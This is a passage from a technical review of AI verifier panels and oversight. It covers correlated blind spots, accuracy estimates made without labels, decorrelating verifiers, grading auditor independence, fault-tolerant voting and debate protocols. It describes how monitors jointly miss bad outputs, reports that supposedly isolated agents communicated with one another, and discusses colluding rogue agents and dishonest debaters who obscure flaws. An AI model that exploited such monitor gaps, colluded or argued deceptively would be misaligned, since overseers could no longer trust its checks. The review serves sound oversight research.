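Suppose the three verifiers from the earlier example keep their overall accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, but are all wrong on the same 5% of outputs and err independently on the rest. The three pairs now agree more often, on 81.6%, 72.6% and 67.9% of outputs, and the pairwise formula counts the extra agreement as extra accuracy.

| Verifier | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate with the blind spot |
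|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 94.7% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 85.3% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 75.3% |

The estimates are about five points too high, roughly the size of the blind spot. This overestimate nearly halves the best verifier's apparent error rate.

The error is larger for the joint miss rate. Suppose the verifiers in the running example share a blind spot covering 5% of bad outputs, and the operator fits the two-group model to three of them. The fit gives a miss rate of 15.8% when the true rate is 20%, and a share of bad outputs of 9.5% when the true share is 10%. If the operator then assumes independence and raises 15.8% to the fifth power, the predicted joint miss rate for five verifiers is 0.01%. The true rate is 5%, about 500 times higher.

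The operator could not tell from the three verifiers' verdicts that the model is wrong. Three verifiers can produce eight patterns of verdicts, whose shares must sum to 1, so there are seven independent frequencies. The model has seven unknowns, and in this case it fits those frequencies perfectly. With five verifiers, there are more independent frequencies than unknowns, so the operator could in principle detect the misfit. In this example, though, the wrong model predicts the share of outputs with any given number of flags to within about 0.01 percentage points, so detecting the misfit reliably would take more than ten million outputs.

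Stronger dependence can be easier to detect. When Corrada-Emmanuel applied the three-verifier solution to classifiers of census records, one trio's errors were so correlated that the estimated share of one class came out as an imaginary number, which is impossible under independence. Another trio gave a plausible estimate of 21% for a class that made up 40% of the test.

Collecting more verdicts doesn't correct a wrong model. *AGORA* (2026) analyses a different mismatch, in which quality varies continuously but the Dawid-Skene model sorts it into classes. As the number of items grows, the estimate converges to the class model that best fits the ratings, but some error remains.

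### Why disagreement reveals only unshared errors

A better formula can't solve this problem without further assumptions. Afrin and Shihab prove this for verifiers that give scores. Leaving out constant offsets, verifier j's score for an output is

score = q + eⱼ

where q is the output's true quality and eⱼ is the verifier's error. Now choose any quantity h that varies from output to output and averages zero. Add h to the true quality and subtract it from every verifier's error:

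(q + h) + (eⱼ − h) = q + eⱼ

The scores are unchanged, and so is anything calculated from them. But the shared part of the errors has changed, and h can be arbitrarily large. If five verifiers all give a code change 9 out of 10, it may deserve a 9, or it may deserve a 4 and all five overrated it by 5.

Disagreement among verifiers therefore measures only the errors they don't share. Suppose each error is the sum of a shared part with variance C and an individual part with variance U, all independent of one another. For n verifiers,

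Variance of the panel's average error = C + U/n
Expected disagreement = U × (n − 1)/n

The shared variance C appears only in the first formula. In a panel of five whose members each have error variance 1, disagreement is 0.8 and the variance of the average error is 0.2 if none of the variance is shared. If nine-tenths of it is shared, disagreement falls to 0.08 and the variance of the average error rises to 0.92. An operator who chose the panel with less disagreement would get 4.6 times the variance in the average error.

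The same ambiguity affects verdicts of approve or flag. With a very large sample, an analyst might notice a small group of outputs that all five verifiers always approve. The analyst can't tell from the verdicts alone whether these outputs are plainly correct or have flaws that none of the verifiers can detect.

### Two outside measures of quality

Afrin and Shihab propose using measures of quality from outside the panel, which they call anchors. A single anchor isn't enough unless it is exact. If it gives q + η, where η is its error, subtracting it from verifier j's score leaves eⱼ − η. The same η appears in every verifier's estimated error, so it can't be distinguished from an error the verifiers share.

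With two anchors, the analyst computes one set of estimated errors from each and takes the covariance between the sets:

Cov(eᵢ − η₁, eⱼ − η₂) = Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ)

Errors in the two anchors do not bias the estimate if they are uncorrelated with each other and with the verifiers' errors. In simulations that met these conditions, the two-anchor estimate was within 0.002 of the true variance of 0.625, while the single-anchor estimate was too high by the variance of the anchor's error.

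The method again requires independence, this time between the anchors and the panel. If both anchors make the same shared error as the verifiers, the error cancels and the method estimates the panel's shared error as zero. Two more language models would therefore be risky anchors for a panel of language models. Afrin and Shihab consider the method most credible when the anchors work differently, such as an exact checker and a held-out judge. They also compared two held-out models from different families and found that their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The two models are therefore unlikely to both be good measures of quality on open-ended prompts.

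The method also needs a lot of data. On the mathematics problems, where the answer key served as one anchor, 80 pairs of answers gave an estimated error variance of 0.017 with a safety margin of about 0.61. Shrinking the margin to the size of the estimate would take around 100,000 pairs.

### Modelling the shared errors

CARE tries to separate quality from shared errors without labels. Zhao and colleagues assume that the judges' scores depend on several hidden factors, which include true quality and confounders such as length or style that sway many judges at once. The method first splits the dependence among the scores into two parts, one from direct links between particular judges and one from a few hidden factors that affect many judges. It then decides which factor is quality and weights the judges accordingly.

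Without an answer key, one version of CARE assumes by default that the factor behind the strongest shared variation is quality. This is sensible if judges mostly respond to quality, but it goes wrong if they mostly respond to polish, as they might when an agent has learned to write plausible errors. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when the assumption is in doubt.

Across 12 benchmarks with 11 to 20 small judges, CARE often did better than simpler methods. It had the lowest error on all six scoring tasks, up to 26.8% below majority voting, and one of its two versions was the most accurate on five of the six classification and preference tasks. But on one preference task, the two versions scored 54.3% and 69.5%, compared with 62.6% for majority voting, and an operator without labels may not know which version to trust.

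Zhao and colleagues also tested worthless answers consisting only of a symbol or a stock phrase. When the answer was just "Thought process:", majority voting accepted it 67% of the time and CARE never did. When it was just "Solution", majority voting accepted it 56% of the time and CARE 37%. CARE was also one of the methods that failed to beat a plain average in Afrin and Shihab's test of selecting answers.

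*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) concludes that such corrections rely on an assumption about bias rather than finding the bias in the data. It suggests testing the assumption with a few trusted labels for each judge and task. An evaluator who controls how items are presented can also show the judge the same item in different forms. Any change in the verdict must then come from the presentation, but this test only exposes biases related to features that someone thought to vary.

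### Accuracies that the verdicts rule out

Disagreement between verifiers sets a minimum on their error rates, whether or not they err independently. If two verifiers disagree on 30% of outputs, one of them is wrong each time they disagree, so their error rates add up to at least 30% and at least one of them is wrong on at least 15% of outputs.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to separate requirements for each class. The method checks, for every possible count of good and bad outputs, whether the verifiers could all meet their requirements. If no count allows this, at least one verifier falls short of its requirements.

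Suppose each verifier must miss at most 20% of bad outputs and flag at most 5% of good ones. On the same 1,000 outputs, verifier A flags 100 and verifier B flags 300. If A meets the requirement, its 100 flags include at least 80% of the bad outputs, so there are at most 125 bad outputs. If B meets it, its 300 flags include at most 5% of the good outputs, so there are at least 264 bad outputs. These can't both be true, so the operator knows that at least one verifier fails the requirement without checking any outputs.

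The reasoning can't identify which verifier is at fault, and it assumes that the outputs have a correct classification. It also never flags verifiers that agree on everything, even when they share a blind spot and are wrong together. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025), Corrada-Emmanuel accepts that logic alone can't detect classifiers that agree but are wrong.

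### How many labels a judge can replace

If some true labels are unavoidable, an operator may hope to estimate how often the agent or a verifier is right by combining a few of them with many verdicts from another model, instead of using a large labelled set. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a limit on how much this can reduce the number of true labels needed.

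The standard method averages the judge's verdicts over a large unlabelled set, then corrects the result by the average difference between true labels and verdicts on a small labelled set. However many verdicts are available, n true labels are then worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method does better when labels and verdicts are yes-or-no and the labelled cases are a random sample. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts match the truth no more often than the evaluated model is right. The judge can then at most halve the number of true labels needed.

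The actual saving is often smaller. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time, and a judge catches half of its errors and wrongly flags 50 in every 900 good outputs. The judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time, but ρ² is 0.20, so 1,000 true labels combined with its verdicts give about as much precision as 1,250 labels alone. A single verifier from the running example, which is slightly more accurate than this agent, would raise that to about 1,860. On two public benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found that judges more than halved the number of true labels needed only when leading models judged a much weaker one, although judges that reported probabilities did slightly better.

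The limit doesn't apply when checking a piece of work is much easier than doing it. If a judge makes a tenth as many errors as the evaluated model, the ceiling rises from 2 to 20. But an operator needs true labels to find out whether the judge is that accurate.

Verdicts alone can therefore show that the verifiers are less accurate than claimed, and sometimes that their errors aren't independent. They can't set an upper limit on the joint miss rate, because any number of unanimous approvals could be shared misses. Setting that limit requires outside evidence, and the most useful outputs to check are those the whole panel approved. In the running example with a 5% blind spot, 1 in 140 of these is bad, so a person who checked 420 of them at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad output. At the 9.1% error rate Kohli measured among unanimous verdicts, 32 checks would give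 the same chance.

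## Ways to make verifiers fail differently

Verifiers can share training data, a developer, instructions, evidence and a specification, and they can see one another's verdicts. An operator can change each of these, and some changes reduce joint misses much more than others. None of them eliminates joint misses, because an error that is hard for one verifier to spot is often hard for a very different one too.

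### What different blind spots are worth

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) simulated an agent that sorts inputs into ten classes and learns from the corrections it gets when a verifier rejects its answers. The verifier accepted any answer on 70% of inputs and checked the rest carefully. After eight rounds of training, 25% of the answers that reached users were still wrong.

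Using four verifiers, any of which could reject an answer, cut this to 14%. The researchers gave each verifier a randomly chosen blind region, so the simulation shows how much decorrelated verifiers would help but not how to get them. The method also requires four checks per answer. Random audits required fewer checks but were less effective. Comparing 40% of answers with the truth, and training the agent on the errors this exposed, lowered the figure only to 22%.

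Rajput and colleagues explain the weak effect by saying that most audits fell where the verifier already worked. That can't be the whole explanation, because the blind region covered most inputs. Another likely reason is that the audits only improved the agent's training, while the extra verifiers also stopped errors before they reached users. Even an agent trained on the true answer to every input was wrong about 25% of the time, and a single verifier with a large blind region would let most of those errors through.

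### Developers, training data and instructions

The large studies of shared errors found that buying verifiers from several developers, the obvious way to vary their training, helps less than people expect. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason, which is that models from different developers can overlap more in their errors than models from the same developer. Each model read the same evidence and judged 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had already rated. The researchers scored the overlap in errors with a simpler form of Goel and colleagues' CAPA measure, on which 0 again means no more overlap than chance. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, from different developers, scored 0.78, while the same Qwen model and its 9-billion-parameter sibling scored 0.52.

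The two larger models both tended to avoid a definite verdict. One claim was that two named men got eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence confirmed the crime and the sentence but did not include the men's names. Both larger models answered that there was not enough information, while the small Qwen model accepted the claim, as the fact-checkers had.

Changing the kind of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares ordinary language models with "decision models" from two vendors. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, and the other also made correlated errors on most of the graded tasks. Possible causes include shared training, overly literal reading and unwritten conventions, but the data can't separate them.

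Replacing a verifier with a stronger model from the same developer can fix some errors but leave others. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), switching from GPT-5.6 Luna to the stronger GPT-5.6 Terra fixed mistakes in finding evidence and deciding what it established. But both models approved a database recovery using the agent's repaired database as evidence, which is circular. Both also rejected a working program because it imported a module that the task hadn't listed.

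Changing the instructions is easier but seems to do less. Rewording them hardly changed Kohli's effective number of judges, and Lifshitz and colleagues' verifiers, which had different instructions, mostly beat repeated runs by small margins. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes judges that predict which of two versions of a product will do better with real users. Two judges that differed in model or instructions agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than either agreed with the real outcomes.

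Verifiers with separate instructions can still check parts of the work that nobody has examined. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives this as the reason a model can usefully check its own output. The verifier starts with finished work, focuses on particular claims and can look up evidence that the agent never sought. Verifiers continue to share errors when none of them examines the relevant claim, or when the evidence can't settle it.

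### Evidence

Verifiers that read the same misleading record can all be wrong even if their reasoning is sound. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a research agent whose search tool reported that it had searched the full text of a document when it had scanned at most a million characters. In one test, three verifiers judged 30 unsupported answers alongside such output, and each accepted all 30. When the researchers reworded the output to disclose what was missing, all 90 verdicts changed to rejections. A fourth verifier reading the original output would probably have accepted the answers too, but a coding agent with access to the tool's source code did find the faults.

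Zanolini (2026) found in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* that monitors' wrong approvals of payments were correlated with the evidence source they shared, and that a rule counting independent sources worked better than one counting votes.

The evidence needed to catch an error is often already in the run's record. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of these no agent acted on it. They estimate that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the failures. These assessments were made by a language model from the records, and nobody reran the tasks with such a judge. The sample also contains only failures, so it can't show how many false alarms the judge would have raised.

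Different evidence leaves the verifiers' reasoning shared. Two records can also have a common origin, in which case they count as one source.

### The specification

If the agent and the verifiers work from the same incomplete specification, the verifiers can do their jobs correctly and still approve a bad output. Sengupta, Briggs and Myshakivskyi (2026), in *Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production*, report such a case from their company. One AI agent built a payment feature from a written contract, and another wrote tests from the same contract without seeing the code. The code passed the tests after two attempts, but it ignored deposits that customers had paid outside the payment system and applied discounts incorrectly. The contract covered neither situation, so tests that followed it could not expose the errors.

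The company responded by adding a step to refine the contract, along with reviews that look beyond it, but the report doesn't measure how many errors these catch. A reviewer who starts from the customer's original request instead of the contract could notice what the contract left out.

A verifier that works out the answer afresh can also expose a defective specification. In *VADE* (2026), a second worker derives each answer from the evidence without seeing the reference analysis. To measure what this contributes, the researchers gave cases in which the second worker had found defects to inspectors who could see the analysis. The inspectors found most numerical errors and gaps in the evidence. However, they missed 16 of 28 cases in which the analysis was consistent but the evidence also supported another reasonable answer, and 7 of 12 conclusions that went beyond the evidence.

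An inspector who follows a sound-looking argument has little reason to think of an alternative. But the comparison is biased towards fresh derivation because it includes only defects that fresh derivation caught, and inspection may catch others that fresh derivation misses. Two workers may also derive the same wrong answer, particularly if they run on the same model.

### Running code, fixed rules and model judgement

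Methods of checking differ in what can fool them. Running a program shows what it does, however plausible the code looks. A fixed rule gives the same verdict on the same input, and persuasion can't change that verdict. A model can judge things that nobody has managed to write as a test or a rule, but the features that sway the agent may also sway the model.

*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* compares these methods on changes to computer networks. A baseline that judged each change from the agents' commands and their immediate results rejected all 45 trials, although 32 had succeeded. When the system observed the network after each change, its decisions matched a separate evaluator's in every trial. Both checked properties that people had specified in advance, so the match doesn't show whether they would detect other faults.

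The same paper contains the test in which two model verifiers, both from OpenAI, accepted all 24 defective dossiers along with the six sound ones. The researchers had made four defective versions of each sound dossier. The defects were an outdated snapshot, output from a command the task hadn't declared, an observation that a later one contradicted, and a monitoring summary presented as raw device output. A rule-based checker accepted the six sound dossiers and rejected all 24 defective ones.

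The researchers wrote the checker's rules specifically for those four defects before running the comparison. The result is good evidence that a rule should handle a defect once someone can define it, but it doesn't show how the checker would do on a fifth kind. The 24 cases are also not 24 independent trials, since they are variations on four defects. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) adds that a rule checker may win only because it has the official requirements or a rule made for the fault. A win can be credited to the method itself only if the model reviewers had the same information.

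Rules can introduce errors of their own. The fact-checking study by Pavlíček and colleagues included a procedure in which two models quote evidence for or against a claim, an auditor model judges what each quotation shows, and a program derives the verdict or abstains. One claim put tourism at 24% of Kenya's GDP, and the evidence gave three figures of 11% or less. Three models, each judging alone, correctly rejected the claim, but the procedure abstained with every combination of models because a rule required the claim to state the period it covered, which it didn't.

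For another claim, that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, the researchers had withheld the real evidence. The procedure rejected the claim by quoting a passage about a prank website called React 365. The program had confirmed that the quotation was genuine, but it had no rule for checking relevance. The models that chose the passage and the auditor that accepted it were all copies of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. The 27-billion-parameter model rejected the quotation when it was the auditor.

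Formal proof checkers apply the strictest fixed rules, but they too rely on a shared specification and can miss mistakes in it. Similarly, a model that writes tests for its own code carries any misunderstanding of the task into those tests.

### Isolation from other verdicts

Verifiers that see each other's verdicts may copy them. Suppose the five verifiers in the running example vote in turn. Each one after the first copies the first verdict with probability c and otherwise judges independently. The joint miss rate is then

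0.2 × (c + 0.2 × (1 − c))⁴

If five verifiers each miss 20% of problems and none copies another, the chance that all five miss the same problem is 0.032%. It rises to 0.12% if the later verifiers copy the first one a tenth of the time, and to 2.6% if they copy it half the time. Each verifier's own miss rate is still 20% in every case, so testing the verifiers one at a time would not reveal the copying.

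Language models respond to one another. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) cites several studies in which models moved towards a stated majority or a confident peer. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), judges rated identical answers differently when shown what other agents had contributed. Some became more generous and others less, so the effect isn't always greater agreement.

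Operators can run each verifier in a separate session and hide its verdict from the others until all have voted. They also need to check that this isolation works, because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another. A simple check is to plant a false verdict where only one verifier should see it and watch whether the others' verdicts change. This tests only one route, so even if the verdicts don't change, operators also need to monitor the shared files and tools through which verifiers could exchange information.

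Isolating verifiers from one another does not prevent errors that they would make on their own. It can also remove useful discussion, although the debates that Laddha and colleagues tested made the judges worse.

### Grading an auditor's independence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a protocol that grades an audit from 0 to 3 in three respects. It uses "substrate" to mean the technical components a system depends on, including its model, tools and hosting.

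| Grade | Organisation | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited one pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records, with an outside witness that exposes later changes |
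| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No shared trained component, a separate data path and fixed checks that others can rerun | Records that protected hardware certifies as it creates them |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, because an adversary can attack whichever part is weakest. A well-paid, independent auditor is little use if its model misses whatever the agent's model misses, and an excellent model is little use if it reads falsified logs.

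An outside company that audits an agent using the agent's own model and reads signed, witnessed records scores 2 for organisation, 0 for substrate and 2 for evidence, so its overall grade is 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90% of this auditor's misses come from causes it shares with the agent. The auditor therefore misses 90% of the agent's missed faults for the same reason and catches nearly all of the rest, which is 9.9% of the faults the agent missed. If the company reports nine-tenths of what it catches, 8.9% of those faults come to light. An internal team with a different substrate and certified records gets grade 1, and on the paper's assumptions it would expose at least 52% of each kind of fault. These figures are calculated from assumed parameters and don't measure any real audit.

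The grade of 0 is a sensible warning in this case, but an agent that merely vouches for itself gets the same grade. On the same assumptions, the outside company would expose 90% of cases where an operator had rewritten the logs, because the signed records show the change whatever model the auditor runs. The protocol therefore requires auditors to publish all three grades. The grade may also be too low if the company uses its own tools and evidence, which can help even when the model is the same.

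The substrate grades can also rank auditors wrongly. For checking the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the protocol would prefer Gemma to the smaller Qwen model because Gemma comes from a different vendor. But Gemma's errors were more similar to the 27-billion-parameter model's than the smaller Qwen model's were. Operators that have measured errors should give them precedence over the grade. For those that don't, the protocol usefully limits the substrate grade to 1 if a developer won't disclose what its model is built from.

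A high evidence grade shows that nobody has altered a record, but the record may still be incomplete. For example, a signed log can preserve the output of a search that stopped halfway. The protocol therefore calls for a separate statement of what each record covers.

### Choosing a verifier to add

If every verifier must approve an output, an added verifier can help only with bad outputs that the existing panel approves. Let b be the share of bad outputs that the existing panel approves (its joint miss rate), and d the share of those that the new verifier catches. The new joint miss rate is b × (1 − d). The formula doesn't include the new verifier's average detection rate over all bad outputs.

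The table shows the effect of adding a sixth verifier to the running example, where the existing panel has a 5% blind spot. The five existing verifiers jointly miss 5.0% of bad outputs, and 10% of the agent's outputs are bad. False alarms are given as a share of the good outputs that the existing panel approves.

| Added verifier | Misses among all bad outputs | Joint misses it catches (d) | False alarms (f) | New joint miss rate | Harm ratio above which it is worth adding |
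|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong but similar | 10% | 10% | 5% | 4.5% | 70 |
| Weak but different | 40% | 60% | 5% | 2.0% | 12 |
| Weak, different and noisy | 40% | 60% | 20% | 2.0% | 46 |

The harm ratio is the harm of accepting a bad output divided by the harm of rejecting a good one. Among outputs that the panel approves unanimously, about 139 are good for every bad one. If a new verifier rejects a fraction f of these good outputs and a fraction d of the bad ones, it rejects 139 × f good outputs for every d bad ones, so it is worth adding if the harm ratio exceeds 139 × f/d. Here the weak verifier is the better choice even with four times as many false alarms.

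A strong enough verifier is a better addition than a weak one, however similar it is to the verifiers already in use. The new joint miss rate can never exceed the added verifier's own miss rate, so one that misses less than 2% of all bad outputs would beat the weak verifier in the table. Verifiers can differ widely in strength. On hard mathematics problems, Rajput and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini missed 42% of a small model's errors, while two stronger verifiers missed between 5% and 9%. One of the stronger two, GPT-4.1, rejected 46% of answers when only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected at least a ninth of the right answers.

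The added verifier also needs a veto. Suppose the panel of five used majority rule and now requires four approvals out of six. An output in the original five's shared blind spot already has five approvals, so it passes even if the new verifier flags it.

Measuring d takes many known-bad cases because only joint misses count toward the estimate. At a joint miss rate of 5%, 1,000 cases yield about 50 joint misses, enough to estimate a d of 60% to within about 14 percentage points. At a rate of 0.032%, getting 50 joint misses would take about 156,000 cases. An operator who compares many candidates on these cases also needs fresh cases to measure the final panel.

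Turkmen and colleagues tested a related way of choosing models for a vote. At each step, they added the model whose answers gave the most new information about the correct answer, given the answers of the models already chosen. On medical questions, five models chosen this way had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. A rule that rewarded accuracy but penalised agreement with the models already chosen did worse than both, with an error rate that levelled off at around 17.3%. Good models often agree because they are right, so this rule added weak ones too early.

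The fact-checking study shows how the benefit of a different verifier can be misread. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, judging alone, was right on 156 of 300 claims. Pavlíček and colleagues then let the quoting procedure overrule it whenever the procedure reached a verdict. This combination was right on 176 claims with a second copy of the same model as auditor, 177 with Gemma, and 186 with the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, although the lead of 186 over 176 could be chance. But the small model was also right on 186 claims when it judged alone, in about a third of the time the large one took. An operator should therefore check whether a different verifier would do just as well alone before adding it to a panel.

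## Guarantees that replace independence with another assumption

An operator who can't show that verifiers err independently can look for a guarantee that doesn't require independence. Several exist, and each depends on a different assumption, such as a limit on how many verifiers can be wrong at once or a reliable way to check an objection.

### Counting faulty verifiers

Suppose at most f of n verifiers are wrong about any one output, for whatever reason. A panel that requires k approvals accepts a bad output only if k verifiers wrongly approve it, so no bad output passes if k is greater than f. Every good output passes if the n − f verifiers that are right can supply the k approvals by themselves. Both conditions hold when

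f + 1 ≤ k ≤ n − f

which requires at least 2f + 1 verifiers. A majority of five therefore tolerates any two faulty verifiers, even if they are copies of each other or are colluding. Requiring four approvals tolerates three misses but only one false alarm, and requiring all five tolerates four misses but no false alarms.

The guarantee holds only if the limit on f does. In the running example with a 5% blind spot, three or more verifiers miss the same bad output 7.9% of the time, so the majority fails that often. Assuming that at most two are wrong would simply exclude these cases. The limit is easier to defend for faults that affect one verifier at a time, such as a crash or a stolen password. For flaws in the models, an operator should count models instead of verifiers. If three of the five verifiers run on the same model, a single flaw in that model can decide the vote.

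### Objections that someone can check

A panel can also require any verifier that objects to name a specific error. A separate check then decides whether each error is real, and the panel rejects the output if any of them is. One competent verifier is then enough to stop a bad output, even if the other four all make the same mistake.

The check reduces the share of good outputs that strict rules reject. In the running example with independent errors, a panel that rejects an output when any verifier flags it loses 22.6% of good outputs. If the check throws out 90% of unfounded objections, the loss falls to 2.5%. If it also wrongly throws out 10% of valid objections, at random, the joint miss rate rises from 0.032% to 0.17%.

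This guarantee can fail in two ways. First, the check can't catch an error that no verifier finds, so if all the verifiers miss the same 5% of bad outputs, the panel still accepts that 5%. Second, every objection goes through the same check, so if it always rejects valid objections to the same tenth of bad outputs, the panel accepts at least that tenth, however many verifiers object.

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind for mathematical proofs. A model called the proposer splits a solution into smaller and smaller parts and lists possible errors in each. A validator then reads the whole solution with one proposed error at a time and decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It judges each error 16 times, and the system rejects the solution if the share of "serious"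 verdicts for any one error reaches a threshold.

The design relies on a specific error being easier to judge than a whole solution. On research-level problems, the same model scored 0.90 at separating good from bad when it judged proposed errors and 0.68 when it judged whole solutions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The table shows the share of bad solutions that each method missed when the researchers allowed it to reject at most 5% of good ones. All three methods used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b.

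| Method | Competition problems | Research problems |
|---|---|---|
| 16 votes on the whole solution | 61.6% | 64.1% |
| Proposer and validator | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Proposer and specially trained validator | 10.4% | 37.7% |

The method limits how many good solutions it rejects and leaves human experts to catch the bad ones that pass. If one candidate in ten is valid, the figures for competition problems imply that an expert would review about 6.8 candidates for each valid one under voting, 3.8 with the proposer and validator, and 2.0 with the trained validator, so even in the best case half of the candidates that pass are wrong. The 5% limit isn't guaranteed to hold for new solutions, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same solutions they used for evaluation.

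Someone who wanted assurance would limit misses instead, but lowering the threshold helps only up to a point. A solution scores zero if the proposer finds no error in it, so the only threshold that catches it is one that rejects every solution. On a third set of problems, the untrained validator caught nearly every bad solution in which the proposer found a real error, yet the system still missed about 15% of all bad solutions. It also used roughly 187,000 tokens (word fragments that a model reads or writes) per solution on those problems.

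With stronger models, the system can find errors that other reviewers missed. Nie and colleagues ran it on 11 of OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts, and it found a mistake in every one. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions still held after they were corrected.

### One honest agent among several rogues

*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) applies similar reasoning to agents that act instead of judging. It describes a process as a graph of decisions, each controlled by one agent, in which some endings are harmful. An agent is responsible for a harmful ending if, at some point on the way there, it could have guaranteed a safe ending whatever the others did. A process has *k-oversight* if at least k agents are responsible for every harmful ending. If k + 1 agents could each have prevented the harm, at least one of them is outside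 any group of k colluding rogues.

In their example, six factories around three lakes each dump one load of waste into either of two neighbouring lakes. Each lake borders four factories, and its fish die only if it receives all four loads. One agent decides for the first three factories and another for the last three. Either agent can keep every lake safe by sending one load to each, because the other agent's factories can then add at most two loads to any lake. The process therefore has two-oversight and stays safe if one agent goes rogue.

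Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of control achieves k-oversight, some division among just k agents does too. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds such a division or shows that none exists.

By this definition, a unanimous panel of five has five-oversight against bad outputs, because any verifier can block a bad output alone. A majority panel whose members vote in turn doesn't have even one-oversight. If the first three approve, none of them could have guaranteed a rejection alone, because the later voters might have approved. With two rogue members, the majority panel blocks a bad output only if the other three all reject it.

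The definition covers what an agent can do, not whether it will recognise the danger. In the blind-spot example, all five verifiers could have flagged the bad output, but none recognised that it was bad. Peer oversight therefore protects against a limited number of rogue agents when at least one honest agent can tell which endings are harmful. It also requires a known graph of decisions, which is realistic for a payment process but much less so for an agent with open access to a computer.

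### Debate

Sometimes nobody can check an objection directly because it is as complicated as the work itself. Debate is meant to reduce it to a question a person can answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of one model that writes a large code change and another that reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. A person can now settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

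This works if one debater can find the flaw and is willing to point it out, and if the person answers the final question correctly. *How to Avoid Debate* objects that it may be unrealistic to assume that the debaters are equally able and that one is truthful. If both debaters had the same blind spot, neither would point out the flaw.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that most of the benefit of debate came from the critic's first message, and that removing the later rebuttals barely changed the judge's accuracy. It recommends testing whether the judge verifies the criticism or trusts it without checking, since a judge that trusts every criticism adds no protection against false ones.

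Even a willing and capable critic can lose to an *obfuscated argument*, in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into hard ones. For example, a quick test can show that the product of two very large primes isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges and asserts that no range contains one. Both debaters know that at least one of these assertions is false, but neither can tell which.

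### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the critic's task in the debate to deal with this. Their critic, called the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover splits its argument into a few subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for those.
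3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 on that subclaim until they reach a claim small enough for a person to judge.

In each round, the prover gains if the estimator's new probabilities contradict its earlier probability in the direction the prover predicted, and loses if they contradict it in the other direction. In the last round, the person's judgement replaces the estimates. Later rounds count for more, so an honest prover can recover its earlier losses when the estimator's error becomes apparent.

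Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points and the prover gains little. The estimator can still maintain that the overall argument fails.

The proof requires that an honest prover can answer every subclaim and that its argument is *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε,

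Pr(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of these favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion is wrong at most 4% of the time, however the errors are correlated. A chain of 100 steps that all have to be right is far less stable. Its ρ is 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

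Under these conditions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the prover answers nearly all questions correctly if training reaches an equilibrium, meaning that neither model can gain much by changing its strategy. The estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover when each round has few subclaims. But the computing power it needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, and going from five to ten multiplies the bound by about 65,000. The guarantee is also an average over questions, so the prover can still be wrong on a particular one.

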